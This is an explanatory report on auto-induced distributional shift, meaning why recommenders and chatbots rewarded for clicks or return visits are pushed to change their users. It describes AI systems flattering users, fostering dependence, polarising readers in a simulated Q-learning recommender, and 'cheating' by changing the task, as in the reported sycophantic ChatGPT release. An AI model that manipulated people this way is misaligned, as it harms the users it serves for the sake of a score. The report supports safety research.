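# Auto-induced distributional shift and the incentive to change users under long-horizon objectives

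## Feedback, horizons and systems that alter their own data

Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a machine-learning system's own behaviour changes the data it receives. This happens wherever a system acts on people and then learns from their responses. A news feed, for example, shapes what its readers click on next, and a chatbot shapes what its users later want from it. When a system's score depends on people's responses, it can raise that score by serving them better, but also by changing their beliefs, moods or preferences so that they are easier to satisfy, easier to predict or less likely to leave. AI safety researchers study when training will push a system towards changing people in this way, and how to prevent it. Most of their experiments use simulated users.

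Suppose a developer rewards a chatbot whenever a user comes back the next day. On Monday, a woman asks it for help with a tax form. If the chatbot explains the form well, she might file it and return on Tuesday with a question about her pension. If it instead dwells on how easily she could get the form wrong and praises her for checking, she might return on Tuesday because she no longer trusts herself to fill in a form alone. The developer's log records the same reward in both cases, so training strengthens whichever behaviour came before it, regardless of why she returned.

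In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because people come back to a useful product. It says it cares less about time spent and clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. In the same post, it admits that its 4o model had in rare instances failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Usefulness does bring people back, but the tax example shows why a return visit is weak evidence of usefulness.

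Something close to the invented case seems to have happened in spring 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes a trial in which OpenAI compared versions of ChatGPT on users. A version labelled HH became the favourite because people returned to it more often. The staff responsible for the model's tone found it sycophantic (flattering and submissive) and warned against releasing it. Managers released it in late April and withdrew it after a public backlash. The account is second-hand, and it describes OpenAI using return visits to help choose a version, which is less direct than training on them.

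The word "dependent" calls for some care here. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*, reports on a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that the bonds can be meaningful, but found that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The argument about incentives requires only that earlier conversations make a person return more often than the benefit of the next conversation would explain.

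### Policies, rewards and horizons

A policy is the rule, learned in training, by which a system chooses its next output or action. A chatbot's policy turns the conversation so far into a reply. A reward is a number that scores how things went. The usual mathematical setting for both is the Markov decision process. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the textbook form, which has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action, and a reward function that scores each step. "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to predict the next state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over H steps.

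That number sets the horizon: how far into the future the rewards reach that training credits to a present action. Many methods use a softer limit in place of a fixed H, a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward the later it comes. Writing r₀ for the immediate reward, r₁ for the next and so on, the policy maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With the discount factor γ at 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its value, and at 0.9 it keeps about 35%. At 0, training is myopic, so each action gets credit only for its immediate reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) explain in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a change in the data can only improve future performance, so a fully myopic learner has no incentive to cause one. They also found that setting γ to 0 does not guarantee this myopia.

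When a system deals with people, the state includes the people themselves. Carroll and colleagues use "cognitive state" for anything that affects how a person evaluates what the system does, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. This report calls it the "user state". The transition function must describe how a reply changes a user, just as it describes how a robot's push moves a box, and the mathematics does not exclude the user's mind from what the system may change. If some user states lead to more reward than others, moving the user into one of them is an ordinary way to solve the problem as posed.

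How much this matters depends on what the developer measures and when. Single-turn feedback training uses ratings or comparisons of individual replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses with a set of reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. A session reward is based on a whole conversation or visit, such as its length or whether the user did what they came to do. A retention reward is based on whether the user comes back, such as the next day or the next week.

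In Monday's conversation, one early reply might unsettle the woman, so that she asks for reassurance ten more times and returns on Tuesday. Single-turn training credits that reply only with its own rating. If the developer rewards long sessions, the reply also gets credit for the ten extra messages, and if the developer rewards retention, it gets credit for her return on Tuesday. The longer the window over which rewards are counted, the more of the change in her it includes. With a short window, a flattering reply can still get a good rating immediately, but a reply that unsettles her gets no credit for what she does later.

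The horizon depends on the reward as well as on γ. A developer could treat each conversation as a single step, set γ to 0, and give a reward if the user returns within a week. The training would be formally myopic, but the reward would still depend on how the conversation affected the user's behavior over that week.

### When a learner changes its own data

In reinforcement learning, the kind of training just described, a system is meant to change its surroundings, as a chess program changes the board. In supervised learning, a program studies labelled examples, such as past visitors paired with what each one clicked, and learns to predict the label of a new example. The theory usually assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed ("i.i.d."), which means that each is a separate draw from one fixed source that the program's predictions do not affect. This assumption does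 no harm when the examples are photographs of cats, because labelling one photograph does not alter the next. But a recommender's predictions determine what people see, which affects what they click on later and whether they visit at all. A recommender that keeps learning from those clicks is therefore learning from data it helped to make.

Krueger and his co-authors coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift", which they define as "an algorithm causing a change in the distribution of its own inputs". They contrast it with shift that comes from outside the algorithm. A crash-prediction program trained on summer data, for example, may do badly when winter brings snowy roads, a change the program did not cause.

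Auto-induced distributional shift takes two forms. In covariate shift, the mix of users x changes, which is a change in P(x). The 2020 paper gives the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory stories attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. In concept shift, the same users respond differently, which is a change in P(y|x), the probability of response y given user x. Krueger and colleagues cite the illusory truth effect, in which people exposed to a fake news story later judge it to be more accurate. They infer that exposure "presumably" also raises future interest in such stories. This is a reasonable guess, but people can believe a story without wanting more like it.

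Some invented numbers show why a developer could miss both. A news feed has 500 partisan readers, whose clicks it predicts correctly 90% of the time, and 500 moderates, for whom it manages 60%. If all of them visit equally often, its overall accuracy is 75%. Three quite different histories could bring that figure to 85%:

- Engineers improve the model, and it now predicts the moderates' clicks 80% of the time. The readers are as they were.
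- The feed fills up with inflammatory stories and 400 moderates leave. The model is no better at predicting anybody, but 510 correct predictions out of 600 is 85%.
- Everyone stays, and months of one-sided stories narrow the moderates' tastes until the old model gets them right 80% of the time.

Counting readers would reveal the departures. Detecting the narrowed tastes is harder because it requires comparing the moderates' clicks with what the same people would have clicked on under a different feed, which ordinary logs do not record. A chatbot can produce both forms at once if users who dislike flattery gradually leave while those who stay come to expect it.

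Auto-induced distributional shift is not bad in itself. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If the warning works, the driver brakes and the predicted collision does not happen. The system has changed its own data and made its own prediction false, as its designers intended. A good tutor likewise changes what a pupil finds easy. Krueger and colleagues also say that they do not want to prevent preferences from changing naturally, for instance through good arguments or evidence.

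A shift can also do harm without improving the system's performance. Krueger and colleagues cite earlier medical work in which patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk from pneumonia because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. A hospital that relied on this prediction and relaxed their care would hurt them and make the prediction wrong, so training for accuracy would not favour this shift.

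The worry about incentives applies to the narrower set of cases in which an unintended shift raises the system's score. Bova (2019), in *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a notice for a Cambridge reading group, gives the example of a program that predicts when a person will want coffee and learns that they have it in the morning. When the person tries to sleep in, the program wakes them up, and its prediction comes true. Waking them looks like a poor move at the time and improves the score only later, so the horizon matters here as well. Krueger and colleagues call this a form of cheating, because the algorithm changes the task instead of solving it. They trace the fault to the instructions, which specified an end, accurate prediction, but not which means were acceptable. Listing every unacceptable means in advance is impractical, and human feedback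 does not remove the difficulty, because a system can earn better feedback by altering the preferences of the people who give it.

### Russell's argument and the 2020 paper

The best-known early statement of the worry is in the opening chapter of *Human Compatible* (2019, pp. 8–9), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. He writes that social media platforms typically design their content-selection algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items shown. According to Russell, the way to do this is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than just to learn what the user likes. A predictable user can be given items they are likely to click on, which brings in more revenue. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. On his account, the algorithm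 therefore learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind, and the consequences include the resurgence of fascism.

An algorithm that maximises clicks over time can gain by making people more predictable, provided that people can be changed at all and that predictable people click more. The claim that the algorithms of the 2010s did this, and on a scale that distorted politics, needs separate evidence. One can accept the first claim and still doubt the second, because changing a person is slow and uncertain, while showing them something they already like gets clicks immediately, and a crude algorithm might never learn to do anything else. Introducing someone to a channel they then follow for months may also give them information they lacked without changing their underlying tastes.

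The incentive to change users also depends on the algorithm's horizon. An algorithm that maximises the chance of the *next* click is not rewarded for making its user more predictable next month. The passage in *Human Compatible* does not specify the horizon of the algorithms it describes. In a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell writes that these algorithms learn to manipulate people "in pursuit of their long-term objective". For this he cites a Wired article of 15 August 2019 that he wrote with Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg. CHAI's *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019), a notice from the Berkeley research centre that Nitzberg directed, summarises the article's proposal: because such algorithms can modify people's preferences, a body like the US drug regulator should require digital clinical trials before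 companies release the algorithms to billions of users.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) later put the point more broadly, warning that a machine may gradually mould a person's preferences "in directions that make them easier to satisfy". He compares this with what culture and propaganda already do for existing power structures. Making people easier to satisfy is different from making them easier to predict. Someone can predictably click on things that make them miserable, which helps a system rewarded for clicks but not one rewarded for approving ratings. The broader version is the one that applies to assistants. Carroll and colleagues, who cite Russell's book for the argument, imagine a user called Alice who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing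 her worries about her health satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. She ends up eating badly and truly content, in a way her earlier self might have found horrifying.

Technical work had begun by the spring of 2019. That May, Bova's reading group took up *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues that already used the example of a recommender that changes its users' preferences or drives them away. In 2020 three of the four researchers published the longer paper that gave the phenomenon its present name. They also separated two questions that Russell's passage does not distinguish, whether a system *could* score higher by shifting its own data and whether a given training method would ever lead it to do so. They built small simulations to test the second.

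## Why long-run rewards make it pay to change the user

Whether a system *could* score higher by changing its users depends on what earns reward and on how people respond, so one can examine the question on paper before training anything. The argument that it could has four premises:

1. The user state affects future reward. What people believe, feel and want helps to determine whether they click, give a good rating or come back.
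2. The system's outputs affect the user state.
3. Some user states that the system can bring about yield more reward than the state the person would otherwise be in, by enough to cover the cost of getting there.
4. Training credits present outputs with later reward.

If all four conditions hold, some policy that changes the user scores higher than any policy that leaves the user alone. The system then has an incentive to change the user, even if it never learns to do so.

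The argument needs every premise. If the user state had no effect on reward, the system would gain nothing by changing it. For example, a program that writes proofs and is rewarded by an automatic proof checker would get the same reward whether its readers ended up elated or miserable. If outputs had no effect on the user state, a system could raise its reward only by learning what a person already likes. If the system could get equal reward from users in any state, its outputs might still change people, but training would not favour one change over another. And if training gave an output no credit for later reward, it would reinforce a change in the user only when that change raised reward immediately, as some changes do.

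A developer can check the first and last premises by looking at the reward and the training method. The middle two are claims about people, and some evidence from real users supports them. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a four-week randomised experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which the type of conversation and the mode of interaction (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) influenced how emotionally dependent people became on a chatbot. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that a model's personality can shift people from seeing AI as a tool to seeing it as a friend, and can create demand for more AI companionship. A retention reward favours creating such demand, so this finding also supports the third premise. It doesn't show whether a system in training would discover such changes.

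### Scoring each step by the person of that moment

Carroll and colleagues give the argument a formal version. An ordinary Markov decision process has one fixed reward function. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has a family of reward functions, one for each user state. The states s of the outside world and the actions a stay as before. The DR-MDP adds a set Θ (capital theta) of possible user states θ, which enter into the other two parts:

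- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the user to θ′ when the system takes action a in state s with a user in state θ;
- R(s, a, s′; θ), the score that a person in user state θ gives to that action and its result in the world.

The first two premises appear here, since the score depends on θ and the next θ depends on the action. Keeping θ separate from the rest of the world also lets two versions of the same person disagree about the same event. For example, a man may have firm views today about what a news feed should show him if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, then hold the opposite views once he is one.

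A developer who wants to train a system in this setting must decide whose scores count. One option, the "real-time reward" objective, scores each step by the person as they are at that step:

maximise over π: E [ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ) ], with t running from 0 to H − 1

Here π is the policy, E is the average over the random outcomes of following π, and Σ adds up the scores for all H steps, where H is the horizon. At step t, the world is in state sₜ, the system takes action aₜ, the world moves to sₜ₊₁, and the user, in state θₜ, gives the score. Earlier actions help determine θₜ, so the policy influences how the user scores later steps.

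Developers can adopt this objective without noticing. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning on total clicks comes close to it, because each click reflects the person as they are when they click. The same is true of a reward for return visits. Developers could instead score every step by how the person would have judged it at the start, but that has its own problems.

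Their main example is a man called Bob. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him conspiracies makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob scores the two actions as follows. (The scores for doing nothing come from an example in the paper's appendix with the same mathematical structure.)

| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracies |
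|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

In his natural state, Bob hates conspiracies, so the system scores −100 when it shows him some at the first step. By the second step he is a conspiracy theorist and rates the next batch +100, which brings the total to 0. The third step adds another 100. A system that does nothing earns 10 at each step.

| Steps so far | Total from always showing conspiracies | Total from always doing nothing |
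|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

The best policy leaves Bob alone if the horizon is one or two steps, but converts him at once and keeps him converted if the horizon is three or more. If training uses a discount factor γ instead of a fixed horizon, then with the same scores, converting him is the best policy whenever γ is above 0.55.

The result depends on the numbers, which Carroll and colleagues chose because they seemed plausible. If the converted Bob gave conspiracies a score of 10 instead of 100, no horizon would be long enough to make up for the first loss. The numbers also don't show that the influence is bad. In the appendix example, an AI personal trainer nudges Diana to exercise while she is tired and scrolling on her couch. She dislikes being nudged, but once a nudge has got her moving, she wants more of them. Her scores are the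 same as Bob's, yet many people would say that the trainer had helped her. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics may not be enough to settle which influence is acceptable.

### A theorem about permanent changes

Bob's case is a single numerical example, but Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result, which relies on a definition of influence. A policy influences the user if the user's states develop differently under it than under a baseline policy of doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if *every* optimal policy for it influences the user. This definition is broad because it includes changes that are side effects.

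Their Theorem 1 covers a restricted class of cases with finitely many states, deterministic transitions, and only two reward functions, one for the user's original state θ and one for a changed state θ′. The user can reach θ′ only if the system takes a particular "influence action" in a particular state of the world, which the system is able to reach. After that, the user cannot return to θ.

Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average real-time reward per step, over an endless run, when the system follows policy π from world state s and user state θ:

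r̄(π, s, θ) = lim (h → ∞) of (total real-time reward over h steps) / h

Let s₀ be the starting state of the world and s′ its state just after the influence action. The theorem applies if there is some policy π and some positive number ε for which

r̄(π, s′, θ′) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ) > ε

where the maximum is taken over all policies π₀ that never change the user. In words, the changed user yields more reward per step, in the long run, than the system could ever get from the unchanged user. If so, then for any sufficiently long horizon H, every policy that is optimal for real-time reward changes the user.

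In the proof, the system reaches the influence action in a fixed number of steps, so it can lose only a fixed amount of reward by doing so. Afterwards it gains at least about ε per step over its best alternative. This total gain grows roughly in proportion to the horizon, so it exceeds the initial loss if the horizon is long enough. The theorem does not cover Bob's case, because he reverts when the system does nothing, but the same reasoning works for him. By converting him, the system loses 110 at the first step (−100 instead of 10) and gains 90 at every step after that.

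The theorem assumes most of what one would want to know about a real system. It does not show that any actual person has a changed state that yields more reward. Carroll and colleagues assume that the reward functions, and the ways users move between them, are known. A "sufficiently long" horizon could be longer than any training run, or longer than anyone keeps using a product. Real people respond unpredictably, change their minds back and have more than two states. The theorem describes optimal policies, which a real learner may never find. It also applies equally to beneficial changes, such as when a tutor gets a pupil who hates algebra to enjoy it.

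### A toy chatbot with a retention reward

In this invented example, a shopkeeper does her accounts with a chatbot every Monday. The developer gives the chatbot one point for each later day that week when she returns. The chatbot can follow one of five policies.

| What the chatbot does | Points per week at first | Points per week afterwards | Total, 4 weeks | Total, 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
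| Helps with the accounts | 2 | 2 | 8 | 24 |
| Changes her mood | 3 | 3 | 12 | 36 |
| Changes a belief | 1 (for 2 weeks) | 4 | 10 | 42 |
| Changes a preference | 1 (for 4 weeks) | 5 | 4 | 44 |
| Teaches her to do without it | 2 (for 4 weeks) | 0 | 8 | 8 |

To change her mood, the chatbot ends each Monday's conversation by dwelling on what the tax office might query. She feels uneasy and comes back an extra time for reassurance. The unease has gone by the following Monday, so the chatbot has to make her uneasy again every week.

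Changing a belief takes longer. For two weeks the chatbot exaggerates how easily people like her make serious mistakes, and she comes back less often because the conversations are less useful. By week 3, she believes she can't trust her own arithmetic. She checks things with the chatbot on four more days a week, and this policy overtakes plain help in week 4.

To change a preference, the chatbot spends a month steering conversations from invoices to her day. This irritates her at first, but eventually she would rather spend her evenings with the chatbot than with her friends. From week 6, this policy is also ahead of plain help in reward.

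The change of mood earns the most points over four weeks, but the change of preference earns the most over twelve. Teaching her to keep her own books might help her most, yet it earns the least over twelve weeks. If the changed belief is permanent, a version of the example with only that change fits Theorem 1, with long-run averages of 4 and 2 points a week. The change of mood does not fit the theorem because it wears off.

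Better service could still earn more than changing the user. Suppose engineers made the chatbot so useful that she found new work for it and came back on five more days each week, starting in the first. Plain help would then earn 60 points in twelve weeks, more than any of the three changes in the table. A change has to be compared with the best the system could do without it, which is why the theorem takes a maximum over all policies that don't change the user.

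Her mood, belief and preference are all part of the same θ. Carroll and colleagues group them because current methods of learning a reward from human feedback cannot separate what people want from how they feel or what they think is true. They accept that this is unsatisfying, and that it seems strange to say someone's reward function has changed when only their beliefs about the world have.

The toy example may be realistic in one respect. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) reported behaviour suggesting that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how their behaviour changes over time, may be better signs of dependence than how long each session lasts. The evidence is self-reported, but if it is right, a retention reward reinforces something closely tied to dependence.

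### Has a satisfied user been served?

One could object that the system has served the converted Bob, since he enjoys his conspiracy theories and sincerely rates them 100. The objection has some merit, because teachers, therapists and friends all change what people want, and judging every change by the person's earlier wishes would mean rejecting much of what they do.

The real-time objective adds up scores from different versions of a person as if they were all on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues construct a case where this favors influencing a person even though both the original and changed versions prefer the system to do nothing. In the original state, the person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In the changed state, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Because the changed person scores both options higher, the highest-scoring policy is to influence them at every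 step except the last. Over three steps, this earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while doing nothing throughout earns 15.

A defender of the objective could answer that higher scores mean a happier person, and that making people happier is worthwhile even if they would not have chosen it. This assumes that the two selves' scores are comparable, which philosophers and economists dispute. Carroll and colleagues think that when all of a person's selves agree, a system should respect their judgment.

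Another defence is that if Bob dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, his first score would be far below −100, and would get lower the longer he expected to remain one. Carroll and colleagues reply that this lets the earlier Bob set his score in response to the later Bob's scores. The later Bob could then raise his own, and the two would keep adjusting their scores indefinitely.

The objection is even weaker when the reward is retention, because people can return without having been well served, as with the tax form. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, describes one participant who found a chatbot's advice useful and meant to come back for more, and another who felt "really sad" to be venting to an AI because there seemed to be nobody else.

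Measuring well-being instead of visits would help with that problem but would not remove the incentive to change users. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) considers a system that estimates a person's true well-being from their behaviour, feedback and language, and tries to increase it. The system's actions can also shape the person's later preferences and beliefs, and optimisation without further constraints ignores those effects, including the risk of manipulation.

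### Users who steer or resist the system

Real users also try to influence the recommender, which the argument so far has ignored. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an online experiment in which people changed their behaviour when they believed that this would get them better recommendations. Even groups often thought naive about algorithms, such as older participants, did so. In the accompanying survey, about 47% of users clearly described doing this in everyday life, 28% said they did not, and the rest gave ambiguous answers. If users respond strategically, changing them might yield less reward than the argument assumes. Two mathematical models from 2025 examine how large this effect can be.

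*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who can steer an algorithm that maximises engagement. The algorithm can offer tempting content, which holds everyone's attention for longer, or content that some users find more rewarding. A user decides deliberately whether to engage, but once she has started, impulse determines how long she stays. In one of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot's affirming replies prolong conversations but delay progress. The user can teach the algorithm what she really wants by refusing tempting content, but she then loses whatever enjoyment it would have given her.

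When other users' behaviour pulls the algorithm strongly towards tempting content, refusing is worth it only for someone who looks far enough ahead. If she discounts her own future rewards by a factor γ per interaction, her effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ). She refuses only if

1/(1 − γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

where r(b) is her reward from the content she values and r(a) her reward from the tempting content. If these are 10 and 8, she has to look more than 5 interactions ahead, and if they are 10 and 9, more than 10. The closer the temptation comes to the real thing, the more patience she needs. A user below the threshold engages with everything, and the algorithm keeps showing her what holds her longest.

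Steering is easier when the user can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click on a button to show disinterest. Suppose the rewards are again 10 and 8, tempting content keeps her engaged twice as long, and pressing the button reduces her reward by 1. By Shirali's formula, the horizon she needs falls from 5 interactions to 3.5.

Shirali assumes that users know their own rewards, that the algorithm knows how users behave, and that a user's interests stay fixed throughout a session. The last assumption matters most here because it rules out the possibility that the system changes what a user wants. The model shows how she can stop the system from misreading her.

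*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users whose opinions do change. Each opinion is a number between −1 and 1. After a click, the user's new opinion is a weighted average of their innate opinion, their neighbours' opinions in a social network and the recommended item. Without a click, the average leaves out the recommended item. A passive user clicks at a constant rate. A reactive user divides their probability of clicking by a fixed number whenever the gap between their current and innate opinions reaches a set tolerance.

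For a user with no neighbours, their own previous opinion replaces the neighbours' opinions in the average. If the innate opinion has a weight of 0.4, the previous opinion 0.1 and the recommendation 0.5, a passive user who starts at −1 and clicks on every item, all of them at +1, ends up at about 0.11. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that for a reactive user whose tolerance is smaller than that drift, the probability of clicking falls to zero. The opinion then returns to −1. In a network the recovery is only partial, because the neighbours keep clicking and pass on the recommendations' influence.

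This protection has a serious drawback for the user, who in the long run stops using the recommendations altogether. It also works only if the user notices the drift, compares it with their original opinion and feels pulled back towards that opinion. It doesn't protect the converted Bob, because he approves of his new views and has no reason to click less. Even a user who watches for drift is not protected from changes that stay within the tolerance.

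The platform in this model either recommends the same item forever or tries something new at intervals and repeats whatever has drawn the most clicks, so it does not respond to resistance as such. A system trained on long-run reward could. If users leave when they notice a large change, abrupt influence earns the system less reward. This strengthens its incentive to serve users well, but also its incentive to change them too slowly for them to notice. One person's resistance may have little effect on the system's choice. In a simulation with 99 passive users and one reactive user, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh found that the platform's overall click rate was almost the same whether or not the reactive user resisted.

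## A simulated recommender that polarised its users to earn more clicks

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) tested whether a learner would act on an incentive to change its users. They first drew a diagram of the problem to show where the incentive comes from, then simulated a recommender of political articles whose readers click more once they are polarised.

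### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Some nodes stand for the system's decisions, some for its rewards, and the rest for anything else that matters, such as a reader's opinions. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second, and the arrows never form a loop. An arrow from a node into a decision means that the system can observe that node's value when it decides.

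Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive, which is an incentive to influence a variable because doing so leads to more reward. Take a system that follows an optimal policy, and let U be its total reward, X the variable in question and o what the system observes. Now suppose that X alone took the value it would have had under some other decision d, with everything else unchanged, and write U(X_d) for the reward in that case. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

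E[ U(X_d) | o ] ≠ E[ U | o ]

For example, suppose a recommender earns a point per click and can show a reader either an angry political post or a gardening post. The political post makes her angry, and she clicks on it 60% of the time, against 50% for the gardening post. If she could see the political post in the calm mood that the gardening post would have left her in, she would click on it 40% of the time. Because her mood changes how often she clicks on the political post, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on her mood. If she would click on it 60% of the time in either mood, her anger would be a side effect and there would be no such incentive. An instrumental control incentive is therefore narrower than the incentive for influence in the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, which includes side effects.

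Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to a reward through X. If the decision can't affect X, or X can't affect the reward, swapping in another value of X_d doesn't change the reward. If there is such a path, some choice of numbers for the diagram will create the incentive. The reader's opinions before she saw any posts fail the test because the recommender can't alter them, even though they affect her clicks. To apply the test to a series of recommendations, one can treat the choice of a whole policy as the single decision.

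The incentive therefore cannot exist without a path, but it may be absent even when there is one. Everitt and colleagues say their method cannot compare the strength of different incentives and requires knowing which variables affect which.

### Two paths from a recommendation to a click

In Evans and Kasirzadeh's diagram, each time step has a recommendation A, a record S of how recent recommendations have done, a reward R based on the change in that record, and a user state θ, which the recommender can't see. The diagram needs θ because two users with the same record can differ in what they will click on next. For example, two students might each have clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university, one because he cares about politics and the other because his friends were in the cover photos. The first is surely more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

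The recommendation at step 1 can now lead to reward in two ways:

- A₁ → S₂ → R₁: the user clicks on the article, the record shows the click, and the recommender earns its reward.
- A₁ → θ₂ → S₃ → R₂: the article changes the user's opinions, which changes how they respond to the next article, and so the next reward.

The designers want the recommender to use the first path. The second makes possible what Evans and Kasirzadeh call "user tampering", in which a recommender manipulates a user's opinions, preferences and beliefs as part of a policy to increase long-term engagement. The second path leads to a reward one step later than the first, so a myopic learner is not rewarded for using it.

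They distinguish tampering that is "learnable" from tampering that a policy "exploits". Tampering is learnable if there is a path through θ and some change to θ along that path would increase expected reward. Despite the name, this does not depend on the learning method. To define exploitation, they imagine running the same training in a world where recommendations do not affect θ. A policy exploits tampering if, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from that of the policy trained in that world.

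The second definition is quite broad because it does not require that the user be worse off, or even that the difference earn more reward. Randomness in training alone could also produce two slightly different policies.

### Thirty recommendations to five kinds of user

In the simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations in a row to one user. Each time it picks a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and it earns 1 point if the user clicks. The user state θ consists of three numbers, the chances of a click on each source. Training drew a user at random for each episode from five types:

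| User | Left source | Centre source | Right source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, averaging 1.055. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users. No article polarises centrist users. Evans and Kasirzadeh capped every click probability at 0.75 because they thought it unrealistic for a user to click on everything from their own side.

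The recommender sees only six counts: how many articles it has shown from each source, and how many of those the user clicked. It learns by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, which brings reward r and leads to a new state s′, it adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

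Here α sets the size of the adjustment, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The discount factor γ was 0.999, so later clicks counted almost as much as immediate ones. If showing a right-wing article leads to states in which left-wing articles get many clicks, repeated updates gradually add the value of those clicks to the estimated value of showing the right-wing article.

Evans and Kasirzadeh chose this method because it provably converges to the optimal policy. A large platform would need a neural-network version, which might settle on a good policy that happened to be safe. Strictly, the proof assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, but the six counts leave out the user's type and the order of the recommendations.

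They then ran the trained recommender for 10,000 episodes with each type of user. With left-wing users it followed a clear sequence:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the episode, it showed centrist and left-wing articles, which tested how the user responded.
2. For roughly the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them.
3. For the rest of the episode, it mostly showed left-wing articles, which the user was now more likely to click on.

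With right-wing users, the recommender did the reverse. With the centrist, whom it could not polarise, it chose sources in proportion to the user's initial preferences. The same three phases appeared with four types of user that were absent from training, and repeated training runs produced nearly the same policy.

The centrist is a partial control, because the polarising phase is missing only in that case, where polarising has no effect. Training a second recommender with the polarisation effect switched off and comparing the two would test the definition of exploitation more directly.

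Evans and Kasirzadeh also compared the trained recommender's rewards with those of two simpler recommenders. One chose sources at random throughout. The other, their baseline, chose at random for the first ten recommendations, then always picked the source with the best click rate so far. The baseline earned about as much as the trained recommender, so tampering brought little or no advantage over the baseline's simple rule.

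The rough figures below for the strong left user help explain this. They are averages calculated from the simulation's settings, not measured results, and they assume the baseline identifies the user's side correctly.

| What the recommender shows | Expected clicks out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Random articles throughout | 7.3 |
| 8 test articles (half centre, half left), then 22 left | 10.8 |
| 8 test articles, then 7 right, then 15 left | 11.4 |
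| Baseline: 10 random, then 20 left | 11.7 |
| Left throughout, with the user's side known | 12.0 |
| 11 right, then 19 left, with the user's side known | 14.8 |

The third row approximates the learned sequence, which earns only about half a click more than the same sequence without the polarising phase. The baseline does well partly because about three of its ten random articles are right-wing, so it polarises the user by accident. Tampering would gain many more clicks if the recommender knew the user's side from the start. Even then, on the same assumptions, showing this user any right-wing articles would raise the total only in episodes of at least 15 recommendations.

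The similar rewards make Evans and Kasirzadeh more concerned, because training kept converging on the unsafe policy even though a less manipulative one did about as well. The similarity also means that a company tracking only clicks couldn't tell the two policies apart.

### Why fixes for reward tampering don't carry over

Researchers had already studied a similar-sounding problem, in which a system tampers with its own reward function. Suppose a cleaning robot learns from its owner how much each kind of tidiness is worth. If the robot can influence what it learns, it might greatly raise its estimate of how much the owner values an easy job, even though the owner's wishes have not changed.

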